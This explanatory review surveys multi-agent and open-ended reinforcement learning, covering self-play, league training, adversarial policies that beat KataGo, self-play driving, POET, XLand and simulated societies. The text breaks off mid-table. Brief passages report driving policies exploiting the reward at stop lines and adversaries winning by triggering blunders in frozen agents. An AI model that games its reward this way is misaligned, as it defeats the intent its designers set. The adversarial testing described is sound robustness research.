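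The researchers then asked two professional games testers to find weaknesses in a fixed pair of agents. On a single unfamiliar map, the testers were winning consistently after six hours, having mapped the agents' preferred routes and coordinated their captures to avoid those routes. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25 per cent of games and drew 6.3 per cent. Varied training had made the agents hard to exploit in general, but they were predictable on any one map and could not learn from their defeats.

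### From chasing the ball to passing it

In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019), agents with spherical bodies and two fixed arms played football in teams of two. They received rewards for scoring, moving towards the ball and sending it towards the opponents' goal, and a penalty for conceding. Their teammates and opponents came from a population of 32 agents, and evolution adjusted the weight of each reward.

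At first both teammates chased the ball. Later they spread out, and passes of more than 10 metres became much more common. Liu and colleagues tested passing by giving one player the ball, placing two opponents in front of it and putting its teammate on the left or right. They ran 100 trials on each side with an early and a late version of the same agent. Completed passes rose from 0 to 76 on the left and from 31 to 56 on the right, while interceptions fell from 100 to 24 and from 90 to 27. The agents received no reward specifically for passing, so this is good evidence of an emergent strategy.

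The same group later used humanoid bodies with 56 controllable joints. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021), the players first learned to imitate recorded human movement, then practised drills such as dribbling and shooting, and only then played matches. Their teamwork might count as emergent, but their dribbling and shooting don't, because the drills trained those skills directly.

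The players learned to divide the work much more reliably than they learned to pass. For about the first 24 hours of match training, they crowded round the ball. After six weeks, exactly one teammate was near the ball more than 85 per cent of the time. In a passing test, the player with the ball kicked it towards its teammate's side only 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected if it ignored the teammate.

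### Winning without getting better

Training an agent to beat its latest opponent improves it only if beating that opponent means it can also beat the earlier ones. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) identifies this as a hidden assumption of self-play. It fails in rock-paper-scissors, where the payoffs to the player choosing the row are:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
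| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

If version 1 always plays rock, version 2 learns paper, version 3 learns scissors and version 4 learns rock again. Each version always beats the one before it, so the training record shows steady success, but version 4 is identical to version 1. The apparent progress disappears against a pool of versions 1 to 3, where every move has an average score of zero.

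Liu and colleagues found signs of such a cycle among their 2019 football teams. Team A won or drew 59.7 per cent of its games against B, B won or drew 71.1 per cent against C, and C won or drew 65.3 per cent against A. Because these figures include draws, they don't prove that each team beat the next more often than it lost. The way the three teams were chosen from a group of ten is better evidence. The selection method finds a mixture of teams that no single team can exploit, and it would have selected one team alone if that team had beaten all the others. Elo ratings, which give each team a single number, didn't show the pattern. They ranked B first and A fifth, and implied that B should beat A 62 per cent of the time.

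Opponents from further back can break a cycle. Bansal and colleagues trained sumo wrestlers against different parts of their opponents' history, then made the resulting agents fight one another:

| Opponents in training | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Most recent fifth | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Most recent half | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
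| Entire history | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Training against only the latest version gave the fewest wins with both bodies. But training against the entire history of versions was little better for humanoids, probably because the earliest versions fall over by themselves, so their opponents learn nothing from them. The table doesn't show that the agents were cycling through the same strategies. In a separate racing contest, training against the latest opponent failed because one agent pulled ahead early and the other never recovered.

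### AlphaStar's league

A pool of past versions contains only the strategies that training has happened to produce. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game *StarCraft II*, also trained agents specifically to find weaknesses. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes three types of agent in its league:

| Type | Opponents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Other main agents and the pool of past policies | Become the final player |
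| Main exploiter | Main agents only | Find weaknesses in the main agents |
| League exploiter | The whole pool | Find weaknesses shared across the league |

A main exploiter only needs to find one trick that beats the main agents, even if it plays poorly otherwise. Once it does, a copy of it joins the pool, and the main agents have to learn to counter the trick. The exploiter then starts again from its initial state, so it can find a different one. The extra agents considerably increase the compute needed for training.

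*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that AlphaStar reached the game's top rank with all three playable races and was rated above 99.8 per cent of officially ranked players. AlphaStar learned from human games as well as from playing against a league of other agents, so its success doesn't show what league training could achieve alone. Its rating came from ordinary online games, which are a weaker test than an opponent trained only to beat it.

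### Games shaped like a spinning top

If cycles are common, self-play's success needs an explanation. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents general strength and width represents how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where players lose on purpose, widest among mediocre strategies, and narrow again near perfect play, where skill matters more than style.

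The paper proves that the cycles in many games are enormous. Suppose both players can use their early moves to signal a number while either could still win. Each strategy can then include a list of which number should beat which, and both players steer the game to that result. This makes any pattern of wins and losses possible, including one long cycle. In noughts and crosses, players can signal 5.58 bits, enough for 2⁵·⁵⁸ ≈ 47 strategies. In Go they can signal at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

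These strategies are artificial, and nobody trying to win would use them. The proof therefore shows that long cycles exist, but it doesn't show that they hinder training or that the top is narrow. Czarnecki and colleagues rely on experiments with nine games as evidence for the overall shape.

The model also suggests how large a pool has to be. In a simplified version, strategies lie in layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Suppose one layer consists of rock, paper and scissors, and each new strategy must beat the whole pool. With a pool of one, training can stay in that layer forever. Once the pool contains all three, nothing in the layer beats them all, so the next strategy has to come from a higher layer. A pool at least as large as the lowest layer it occupies guarantees progress, provided the learning algorithm can find a strategy that beats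 every member. If the layers do get smaller towards the top, stronger agents need fewer opponents. This may be one reason starting from human games helped AlphaStar, since training could then begin above the widest layers.

### Opponents trained to find one weakness

In work published in 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues applied the idea of an exploiter to finished agents. They froze fighters that Bansal's team had released and trained new opponents solely to beat them. The new opponents often won without appearing to fight. In a contest where a runner has to get past a blocker, the adversarial blocker collapsed into a strange position on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

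As a control, Gleave's team hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner then did much better against the adversarial blocker, although worse against a normal one. So the adversary had been winning because of how the runner's network responded to seeing its position, not by physically blocking the runner.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used the same approach against KataGo, a leading Go program that had learned mainly by self-play. Their adversaries won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The adversaries didn't play Go well, but led KataGo into serious blunders. In the best-known attack, KataGo surrounds a group of the adversary's stones with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't defend it until it is too late.

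The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, so it doesn't depend on a quirk of one network. Human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

Wang and colleagues report that the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained against their attack. In 2024, Tom Tseng and other members of the group tested three defences: training on positions typical of the attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three.

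These results complicate the spinning-top account. If an ordinary club player can beat the adversary, as its poor play suggests, then KataGo, the club player and the adversary form a cycle like rock, paper and scissors. KataGo may be further from perfect play than its results against people suggest, and so not yet in the narrow part of the top. If so, beating every human doesn't show that a program has got past the cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves warn that training can produce an agent that beats its assigned opponents but is easy to exploit, and they cite tricks that human players found against OpenAI's *Dota 2* program.

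### Learning to drive among copies

Driving should suit self-play better than a game in which opponents look for weaknesses, because most drivers aren't trying to make one another crash. The best-known example is Gigaflow, which Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented in 2025. *SHRED* (2026) describes it as a single policy that controlled cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) says it trained on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in ten days. Its developers reported that it outperformed earlier systems on three driving benchmarks, although it had never trained on human driving.

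Gigaflow varied the weights of its rewards during training, so one network learned to drive in many styles and didn't rely on identical copies of itself as opponents. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* trained driving policies without this variation, using ordinary self-play for up to 100 billion steps. It measured how often they caused collisions among copies of themselves and in traffic controlled by a simple car-following rule. More training didn't close the gap in collision rates between the two kinds of traffic, even with a more detailed reward.

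*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to build on Gigaflow's ideas for use in Tartu, Estonia. The policies trained only on a map of the city. In scenarios the researchers constructed, the policies almost always turned from the correct lane and got through junctions without collisions. But they did worse than Gigaflow on two benchmarks, CARLA and Waymax. They ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines and relied too much on other cars to cooperate.

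Self-play naturally produces the last of these failures. If every other car in training brakes when a policy pulls out, the policy never learns that pulling out can be dangerous. *SPACeR* (2025) describes such divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and addresses it by rewarding policies for driving as a model of human drivers would. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises a related method, penalising departures from recorded human driving, for preventing self-play from exploring beyond those recordings.

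### What a high win rate guarantees

A win rate is an average over the opponents in the test. A policy that loses to only one style of play in a thousand will win 99.9 per cent of its games against randomly chosen styles. An adversary that can practise against the policy needs to find only that one style, and can then use it in every game. KataGo's record against strong players is therefore compatible with its defeats by the adversary.

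In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can beat a policy on average if the policy is part of a Nash equilibrium and plays each side equally often. Choosing rock, paper or scissors with equal probability has this property. Nobody can check every possible opponent in Go or *StarCraft*, so researchers can instead freeze a policy, train new adversaries against it and report how much training the adversaries need to win. Even if they all fail, a different adversary may still succeed.

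In driving, even reaching an equilibrium would not guarantee safety. Two oncoming cars on a narrow road can pass safely if both keep left or if both keep right, and each convention is an equilibrium. A policy trained only with copies of itself may follow one convention perfectly and still crash into a driver who follows the other.

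## Agents trained on problems generated as they learn

Opponents can make a game such as hide-and-seek harder, but the game itself stays the same. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm, developed at Uber AI Labs, that also changes the problem, by generating obstacle courses while it trains simulated walkers to cross them.

### How POET pairs courses with walkers

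The walker is a two-dimensional body on two legs, with a motor at each hip and knee. A small neural network uses 10 distance readings and 14 measurements of the walker's posture and movement to control the motors. The walker gains points for moving forward and loses a few for tilting or using its motors heavily. Falling loses it 100 points and ends the attempt. The researchers call a course solved if the walker reaches the far end with at least 230 points.

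A short list of numbers describes each course's features, such as the range of gap widths, the range of stump heights and the roughness of the ground. POET starts with flat ground and an untrained walker, then repeatedly generates new courses, trains walkers and tries transferring them between courses.

Once a course's walker scores at least 200 on it, POET can use that course to make new ones. It makes 512 candidates by copying eligible courses and randomly changing their settings, for instance by widening the gaps by 0.4 units. Each candidate starts with a copy of its parent's walker. POET rejects the candidate if that walker scores below 50, which suggests the course is too hard to learn from, or above 300, which suggests it is too easy. Among the rest, it favours those that differ most from earlier courses. The main experiment kept 20 courses active, and new courses replaced the oldest.

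Each walker trains on its own course using evolution strategies. POET tries 512 slightly altered versions of the walker's network and shifts the network towards those that scored better. At intervals, it tests every walker on every other active course, both before and after one training step there. If a walker beats the one already training on that course, POET replaces the loser with a copy of the winner.

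### Training directly, and training gradually

Wang and colleagues trained new walkers directly on five difficult courses that POET had generated and solved, using the same learning method. The best of five attempts at each course scored between 13.6 and 39.6. These walkers had learned to go forward until they met a serious obstacle and then stop.

The scoring makes this habit hard to lose. Suppose a walker has 20 points when it reaches a wide gap. It would finish with 230 if it got across and −80 if it fell. On average, jumping then beats stopping only if it succeeds more than about 32 per cent of the time, and a beginner almost never succeeds.

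The researchers also tried training a walker gradually. They started it on flat ground and made the obstacles slightly larger each time it scored 200, until the obstacles matched those of a course that POET had solved. They graded these target courses by how many of three criteria they met: gaps up to at least 6 units wide, stumps up to at least 2.4 units high, and a roughness of at least 4.5. The corresponding values in the standard hard version of this walking test are 3, 2 and 1. Gradual training often succeeded on courses that met one criterion but fell well short on those that met two or three.

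The comparison favours POET in some respects. The targets were courses POET had already solved, and Wang and colleagues accept that it can't guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. The gradual approach had the same amount of training as POET had used along the target's line of ancestors, which excludes POET's training on other branches. A cleaner test removed only the transfers. In three runs without transfers, POET solved no course that met all three criteria, whereas each of the three standard runs solved some.

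### A detour over stumps

In one chain of transfers, a walker on flat ground had learned to move along in a crouch. Its course then produced a new one with small stumps. Wang, Stanley and Clune (2019), in *POET*, give the scores:

| Iteration | Event | Score on flat ground | Score on stumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | A copy of the crouching walker starts on the stumps and often stumbles | 298 | 207 |
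| 1,175 | The walker on the stumps has learned to stand and jump, and a copy replaces the croucher on flat ground | 311 | 304 |
| 2,300 | The standing walker has adapted to flat ground | 349 | – |

To test whether the detour was necessary, the researchers kept training the crouching walker on flat ground for 3,000 iterations without transfers, and its score reached only 309. The standing walker was therefore only slightly better when it arrived, and most of its advantage came from further training.

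Crouching was a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the gait made it worse even though a very different gait would have been better. On flat ground, a half-standing walker may well be slower or less stable than a croucher. But a croucher keeps tripping on the stumps, so small changes towards standing help there. By the time POET tried the walker on flat ground again, it was already past the half-standing stage. In Avida, some lineages reached EQU only through a mutation that lowered their fitness. A POET walker can avoid such a loss if the intermediate steps are useful on another course.

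Each of the three standard runs included about 19,000 tests of an agent on another agent's course. In roughly half of these tests, the visiting agent replaced the resident one. That proportion probably overstates how often transfer helped, because some visiting agents won by luck.

### What Enhanced POET changed

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) made it harder for an agent from one course to replace the agent on another by luck. The incoming agent had to beat the best of the existing agent's last five test scores, both before and after a training step. With the original type of course, the method generated equal variety and difficulty with about 20 per cent less training.

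They also replaced the measure of novelty. The first version compared the numbers that described each course, so a different kind of problem would have needed a new measure. Enhanced POET instead ranks all current and past walkers by how well they do on a course, and compares the rankings. For three walkers, the ranks become 0.5, 0 and −0.5. If a second course puts them in the same order, the distance between the courses is 0, however different they look. If it reverses the order, the distance is

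√((0.5 − (−0.5))² + 0² + (−0.5 − 0.5)²) = √2 ≈ 1.41

A walker that keeps one leg raised, for example, wastes energy and may come last on flat ground, but it may come first among high stumps. This measure required 82 per cent more training than the old one on the original courses, but it could compare courses that no short list of numbers described.

Enhanced POET generated the ground with a neural network that took a horizontal position and returned a height. Mutations could add parts to this network, so the terrain could keep getting more complex.

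The researchers repeated their controls with 15 courses, one each from the early, middle and late parts of five runs. They used evolution strategies and proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm behind the hide-and-seek agents. For the gradual version, they raised the ground from flat to its final shape in 50 steps. Both approaches could solve early courses but did significantly worse than POET on middle and late ones. Since the results were similar with two quite different learning algorithms, a weakness of evolution strategies is unlikely to fully explain them.

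The number of new courses that the original POET had generated and eventually solved levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's count was still rising at 60,000, though somewhat more slowly after 30,000.

### Millions of games in XLand

POET varied the terrain but always set the same task, moving to the right, while DeepMind's XLand varied both terrain and task. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand as a three-dimensional simulator that combines generated landscapes with generated games for up to three players. The landscapes have ramps and several levels, with cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs that players can carry. Each player has a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or player for three seconds and then returns it to its starting place.

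The games are built from a few relations: being near something, being on it, seeing it, holding it, and the opposite of each. Hide-and-seek needs only two goals, seeing and its opposite. Other goals combine several relations, such as holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one. A player earns one point for every step in which its goal is met, up to 900. It sees first-person images and its own goal, but not its score or the other players' goals.

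Before the agent trains on a task, the program compares its results with those of a player that moves at random. Each plays the task ten times. The thresholds below are examples from Stooke and colleagues, and the scores are invented:

| Agent's ten scores | Random player's average | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 or 1 | 0 | Reject: the agent must beat the random player by more than 2 every time |
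| 20 to 200 | 1 | Accept |
| 100 to 600 | 1 | Reject: the agent has already scored above 450 |
| 50 to 300 | 40 | Reject: the random player must average below 5 |

The thresholds evolved along with a population of agents, much as the internal rewards did in the capture-the-flag experiment. As training went on, the selected games became more competitive and the opponents stronger.

The researchers trained five generations of agents in this way, and each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one. In the first two generations, agents earned rewards for reaching their goal, then for undoing it, then for reaching it again. This encouraged them to keep changing things. Under the normal reward, an agent that has met its goal risks losing points if it touches anything. An early agent with both this reward and task selection scored at least one point on 84 per cent of the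 test tasks after 16 billion steps, while agents without either learned nothing useful.

### What the XLand agents could do

The main test had 11,746 tasks that the agents had not trained on, drawn from 1,678 combinations of landscape and game, each played with seven different co-players. The final agent scored at least one point on 95 per cent of the tasks, including every task that people could solve, according to Stooke and colleagues. This threshold is low, because an agent needs to meet its goal for only one step out of 900 to score a point.

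Other results are better measures of skill. The researchers estimated a good score for each game from the best mixture of their trained agents. The final agent's median score was 112 per cent of that estimate, and its score at the tenth percentile was 82 per cent. The estimate came from other agents, so an agent can score above 100 per cent without playing perfectly. On 42 hand-written tasks, including capture the flag, the final agent averaged 585 points, or 65 per cent of the maximum.

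When an agent didn't know how to reach its goal, it often tried different things until the goal was met. It couldn't see its score, so it had to recognise success from what it observed. Nobody programmed this experimentation, but the early reward for reaching and undoing goals had directly encouraged agents to rearrange their surroundings, which makes the experimentation a weaker example of an emergent strategy than the hiders' forts.

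Stooke and colleagues also report simple tool use. Many XLand goals directly reward putting an object in a particular place, so carrying a cube to a base to meet such a goal is part of the task. Moving one object to reach another better fits the definition of tool use, and one of the hand-written tasks tested this.

The agents tended to use methods that worked fairly well in many games, even when a better one existed. For example, they would use the gadget to remove a player who was holding an object they needed, regardless of that player's goal, so in a cooperative game they could remove a partner who was about to help. Half an hour of further training on an unfamiliar task could greatly improve the agents' scores, so they often hadn't found the best approach at first.

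DeepMind's next agent, AdA, had several attempts at the same unfamiliar task. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compares the agent's rate of improvement with people's.

On 30 hand-written test tasks, both AdA and human players improved with more attempts. On most tasks, AdA improved at least as quickly as people did, especially over the first few attempts. One version of the comparison scales each side's results by its own best score, so it shows how quickly each improved but not which played better.

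### Language models that write the tasks

POET and XLand generate candidate problems largely at random and then filter them. More recent systems use a large language model to write the problems. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), a model writes training tasks for agents that play Craftax, a game of exploring and crafting. The model uses a programming interface that controls the starting world and a few of the game's rules. It is instructed to concentrate on one skill that holds the agent back, and generally not to send the agent back to earlier floors, so people have already made some of the judgements about what is worth learning.

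Other systems generate tasks for language models that operate software. *CuES* (2025) generates training tasks for environments that have none. In tests on AppWorld, BFCL and WebShop, its tasks were at least as varied as those in hand-made collections and at least as feasible for an agent to carry out. Variety and feasibility don't by themselves establish that an agent learns more from the tasks.

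*GRADUS* (2026) gives figures for the trained agent. It generated a curriculum for a model with 30 billion parameters and tested it on two benchmarks that involve using software over several turns:

| Model that wrote the curriculum | τ²-Bench | CAR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 59% | 47% |
| Qwen3-235B | 76% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 83% |

The choice of writer changed scores by 13 points on one benchmark and 21 on the other. But the writer supplied solutions as well as tasks, so some of the gain may have come from imitating a stronger model rather than from better-chosen problems. *GRADUS* also warns that checking solutions can act as "a hidden curriculum selector", because if the system keeps only tasks whose solutions it can verify, skills that are hard to check may drop out of the training.

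### Where the supply of new problems ends

In the original POET, stump heights changed in steps of 0.2 up to 5, and gap widths in steps of 0.4 up to 10. That allows at most 351 ranges of stump height and 351 of gap width, or about 123,000 combinations. Roughness and the placement of obstacles add endless variations, but no new kind of obstacle. Enhanced POET can in theory produce any landscape, but the walker's body never changes, so it can physically cross only a limited number of kinds of ground. Wang and colleagues expect that Enhanced POET would also eventually run out of new courses, and they attribute this to the walking environment rather than the algorithm.

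XLand has far more combinations. Its generator can produce more than 10³⁷ two-player games from about 200 basic relations, but many of these games require similar skills. For example, swapping the three colours around can turn one game into six that need the same skills. Stooke and colleagues call their process potentially open-ended, limited by what the simulator can express and what the agent's network can learn. No combination of near, on, seeing and holding would require an agent to light a fire or invent a language, because the simulator has no rules for either.

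A language model can draw on a much wider range of ideas, but in Craftax it can only create what the programming interface allows. *GRADUS* has the narrower aim of covering the behaviours that one environment requires. An agent could score highly in that environment without any open-ended process.

Even an infinite supply of problems may not make learning open-ended. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, study a much simpler setting, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown pay-offs. They ask how much the agent must know about its environment to earn a given reward, and call the environment open-ended if the average amount can keep growing in proportion to the number of choices. An environment with infinitely many unrelated options doesn't meet this definition, because the average after T choices is at most the natural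 logarithm of T, which is 6.9 after a thousand choices and 13.8 after a million. Their proof doesn't cover POET or XLand, but it is a reason to ask whether each new problem builds on what the agent learned from earlier ones, as the stumps did for the walker on flat ground.

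## Farming, shared tools and customs in simulated societies

Agents that share a world can leave lasting changes in it, such as fertile ground or written notes, that other agents can build on. Researchers have used four simulated worlds of this kind to look for the beginnings of farming, technology and culture. In *JaxLife*, Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024) evolved agents that can program robots. In *Emergence of Agriculture in an Artificial Society of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues, 2026), agents learn to gather food among crops and weeds. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025), four agents share a version of the crafting game Craftax. The agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) are language models that write notes for one another.

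| World | What the designers built in | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| JaxLife | An action that makes ground more fertile; robots that agents can program | Stripes of fertile ground where both agents and robots moved |
| Farming study | A crop, a weed and water; actions for carrying and harvesting | Watering, weeding and sowing, each in its season |
| Multi-agent Craftax | Crafting tables and a reward for placing one | Agents mostly used tables that others had placed |
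| TerraLingua | Language models, personality traits and lasting notes | Shared guides, energy-sharing schemes, orders and manifestos |

An apparent invention is weaker evidence of emergence if it was already in the agents' list of possible actions, or if it comes from how an observer labelled their behavior. With language models, it may also come from the human writing they were trained on.

### Fertile stripes in JaxLife

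JaxLife has no fitness function. Each agent is a neural network that gains energy by eating and spends it on actions. Once it has enough energy, it can copy itself, with small random changes to the network. Agents can also spend energy to make the ground produce more food, but altered ground gradually returns to its natural state.

The robots in JaxLife need no energy and act several times for each step an agent takes. A message sent to a robot changes its program. Lu and colleagues designed robots by hand that could patrol, carry agents or fertilise a large area. They also proved that, in an infinitely large world, a row of robots could carry out any computation. These designs show only what it is possible for agents to build.

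The main run had 128 agents and 32 robots and lasted 65,536 steps. At first the world looked random, but the agents then formed a diagonal band of productive ground and travelled along it. Energy use rose sharply, then fell when the band collapsed. While the band existed, the robots moved along the same diagonals and their average setting for the fertilising action was high. Lu and colleagues present the band as agriculture and the robots' part in it as tool use.

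Fertilising was one of the basic actions in JaxLife, so it didn't have to evolve. Agents also perform all their actions at once, so one that constantly moved diagonally, ate and fertilised would leave a stripe of fertile ground without responding to anything around it. Selection could still favour such an agent, but its behaviour would be much simpler than tending a field. The robots' movements show that they took part, but not that the agents depended on them. Running the same world without robots would test whether they did.

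The evidence for communication is that saliency rose gradually over the run. Saliency measures how much an agent's actions would change if the messages it received changed slightly. Random mutation alone could produce such a rise. In the simplest case, an action equals the message multiplied by a single weight, and the saliency is the size of that weight. If the weight starts at zero and each generation adds or subtracts a random amount, typically 0.1, its typical size after 100 generations is 0.1 × √100 = 1, even if the messages carry no useful information.

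With 256 agents, saliency stayed near zero, which counts against this explanation. Lu and colleagues suggest that agents with too many unpredictable neighbours learned to ignore messages. The researchers leave experiments that disable communication to future work.

Lu and colleagues varied the number of agents from 32 to 256 to test the effect of more computing power. They saw no meaningful patterns with 32 agents, but larger populations produced stripes. Energy use per agent stayed roughly constant in populations below 256, but with 256 agents it rose and then crashed as they exhausted their main food source. More computing power brought larger patterns and stronger swings, but not clearly more complex behaviour. Lu and colleagues also warn that results can vary wildly with the starting conditions, so some of the differences between population sizes may be due to chance.

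### How farming paid

Hamon and colleagues built their world around a choice between foraging and farming. It is a grid of 30 by 30 cells with a patch of water in the middle. Wild plants appear at random and give a small, fixed reward. The crop can give a much larger one, but it is uncommon and a worthless weed crowds it out. Summer and winter each last 20 steps. Crops and weeds die at the start of winter and leave only their seeds, which can germinate the following summer. The strength of the crop's germination in a cell is

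g = αc / (1 + βw)

where c and w are the numbers of crop and weed seeds, and α and β are constants. With invented values of 0.6 for α and 2 for β, a single crop seed has a strength of 0.6 on its own and 0.2 beside one weed seed. Removing weeds before they scatter their seeds therefore helps next year's crop, although it costs a little and earns nothing at the time.

Watering matters even more. According to the published formula, a fully grown crop plant is worth (1 + t)/2, where t is the number of steps its cell has been watered that season. An unwatered plant is worth 0.5, half as much as a wild one, and a plant watered for nine steps is worth 5.

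Agents can move, pick up and drop water or seeds, harvest, and protect the plants around them. They receive rewards only for eating, and small penalties for their actions. The four agents in the basic experiment learned separately, using proximal policy optimisation, over a million episodes of about 25 years each.

The agents began as foragers. Over roughly the first half of training, they moved less, ate fewer wild plants and carried more water. By the end, they removed weeds in summer and spread water and crop seeds in winter. These are emergent strategies, and carrying water to make a plant grow also fits the definition of tool use. The crop did no better with untrained agents than in a world with no agents, so it didn't spread by itself.

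Farming arose only when wild food was scarce and the discount factor was high. The successful example used a factor of 0.999, at which a reward ten years (400 steps) away keeps about 67 per cent of its value, compared with less than 2 per cent at 0.99. When wild food was plentiful, agents kept foraging even though farming could have earned them more. Hamon and colleagues interpret foraging as a local optimum, like the crouching gait of the POET walker.

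The agents had no single action for farming, so they had to discover which simple actions to combine and when. But the designers had made watering and weeding beneficial, so the experiment shows that agents can assemble a farming routine by trial and error, not how often real environments provide the conditions for one. Hamon and colleagues call the last stage "full domestication", although the plants have no genetic variation and so cannot change as real crops did.

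The researchers then made wild food scarce and later plentiful again. The agents took up farming and didn't go back to foraging. Hamon and colleagues describe this as lock-in, but the agents may simply have kept the better option once they had found it. In a simplified mathematical model without learning, foragers switched to farming when the growth rate of wild plants fell below a threshold, and farmers returned to foraging only when it rose well above that threshold.

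### Cheaters and clones

Farming didn't appear with more than about five agents. According to the study, this was because cheaters ate the crop without doing the work. Suppose a worker uses 1 unit of energy on a task that adds 5 units to the harvest, and everyone shares the harvest equally. With four agents, the worker gains 5/4 − 1 = 0.25 units, but with six it loses about 0.17, so it does better to leave the work to others.

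This account is plausible, but the larger groups never established farming, so the result doesn't show cheaters ruining an existing farm. Having more agents learn at once also makes the world less predictable for each of them, which could prevent them from discovering farming. When agents kept their positions between episodes, the limit rose to about ten, which suggests that it depends partly on details of training.

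Hamon and colleagues then let successful agents multiply. An agent whose total reward passed an upper threshold produced a copy with the same policy, and one that fell below a lower threshold died. Populations that farmed grew to the maximum of 32 agents, while the others stayed at about 15. The farming populations' crop also grew faster than linearly over time and kept growing after the population reached its limit.

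The study calls this copying "social learning" and describes it as a firewall against cheaters. But a new agent inherits its parent's whole policy at birth rather than learning it by watching others, so the process is closer to the reproduction of digital organisms. It is also unclear why copying should stop cheaters, since agents reproduce according to their own reward, and one that shares the harvest without working earns at least as much as a farmer. Copying may instead help because each new agent already knows how to farm and doesn't have to discover it. Adding a few trained cheaters to a large farming population would help to separate the two explanations.

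### Other agents' crafting tables

In the multi-agent version of Craftax, an agent earns one point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements in an episode. To make a pickaxe, it must be near a crafting table, which another agent may have placed. An agent that finds an existing table can save its wood and move on to harder tasks.

Ye and colleagues recorded which agent placed each table and which agents used it. Agents used their own tables less than 10 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected if four agents chose tables at random. Perhaps agents that had just spent their wood on a table had to leave to find more while others used it. Placing a table is a built-in action that the game rewards, so only the sharing is emergent, and it can happen without agents intending to help.

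Agents trained together had about the same overall score as an agent trained alone, but they more often reached difficult achievements such as collecting coal and placing a furnace. Ye and colleagues attribute these extra achievements to shared tables and furnaces. The tracking data are good evidence that agents used one another's tables, but weaker evidence that sharing explains the extra achievements, since other agents can also help by drawing zombies away. Training agents in a version where they can use only the tables they made themselves would test the explanation directly.

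To test whether agents also learned by watching others, the researchers trained newcomers alongside expert agents. In one version, the newcomers could see the experts. In the control, the experts were invisible but still moved around and placed tables. Newcomers in both versions could benefit from the experts' tables, so any difference had to come from seeing the experts. In a third version, the experts became invisible after 50 steps of each episode.

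| What the newcomer could see | Average achievements |
|---|---|
| No experts | 15.44 |
| Experts throughout | 14.44 |
| Experts for the first 50 steps | 14.68 |

The experts themselves averaged 15.84. Ye and colleagues combined these results into a cultural transmission score, which averages the gains in the last two versions and divides by the experts' score:

½ × (14.44 − 15.44)/15.84 + ½ × (14.68 − 15.44)/15.84 ≈ −0.056

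The margin of error was 0.083, so the score is indistinguishable from zero. With an added training objective that rewarded agents for predicting what others would do, the score was −0.010, also close to zero. Ye and colleagues therefore count the shared tables as a benefit of living together rather than as learning from others.

The control separates the two well, but the experts had little left to teach. Newcomers that matched the experts exactly would have scored only (15.84 − 15.44)/15.84 ≈ 0.025, well within the margin of error. The test rules out a large benefit from watching, but it could easily have missed a small one.

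The agents also rarely stayed within sight of one another. A bonus for staying close kept them together but lowered their achievements. Ye and colleagues suspect that current agents learn too little from their neighbours to make up for the exploration they lose by staying nearby.

### Notes that outlive their authors

TerraLingua starts with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid. Each has 50 units of energy, loses one per step, and dies when its energy runs out or after 100 steps. At each step, a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, chooses the agent's action. Agents can move onto food, give or steal energy, send messages, and use 50 units of energy to reproduce. They can also create artefacts, pieces of text that stay in the world after their author dies. Other agents can read, carry, change or destroy them.

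The model's weights never change, so agents carry information forward only in a short private memory, in messages and in artefacts. Most versions give each agent personality traits, such as dominance and agreeableness, which its offspring inherit with small changes.

A second set of language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as an "AI Anthropologist". They labelled behaviour using a prepared list of categories that included altruism, cultural norms and division of labour. They also scored each artefact's novelty and inferred which earlier artefacts had influenced it. In a line of descent 50 links deep, each of 50 artefacts apparently drew on the one before it.

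The researchers ran each version five times, for up to 3,000 steps or until every agent had died. These are the averages for five of the eight versions:

| Version | Steps survived | Artefacts per agent | Deepest line of descent |
|---|---|---|---|
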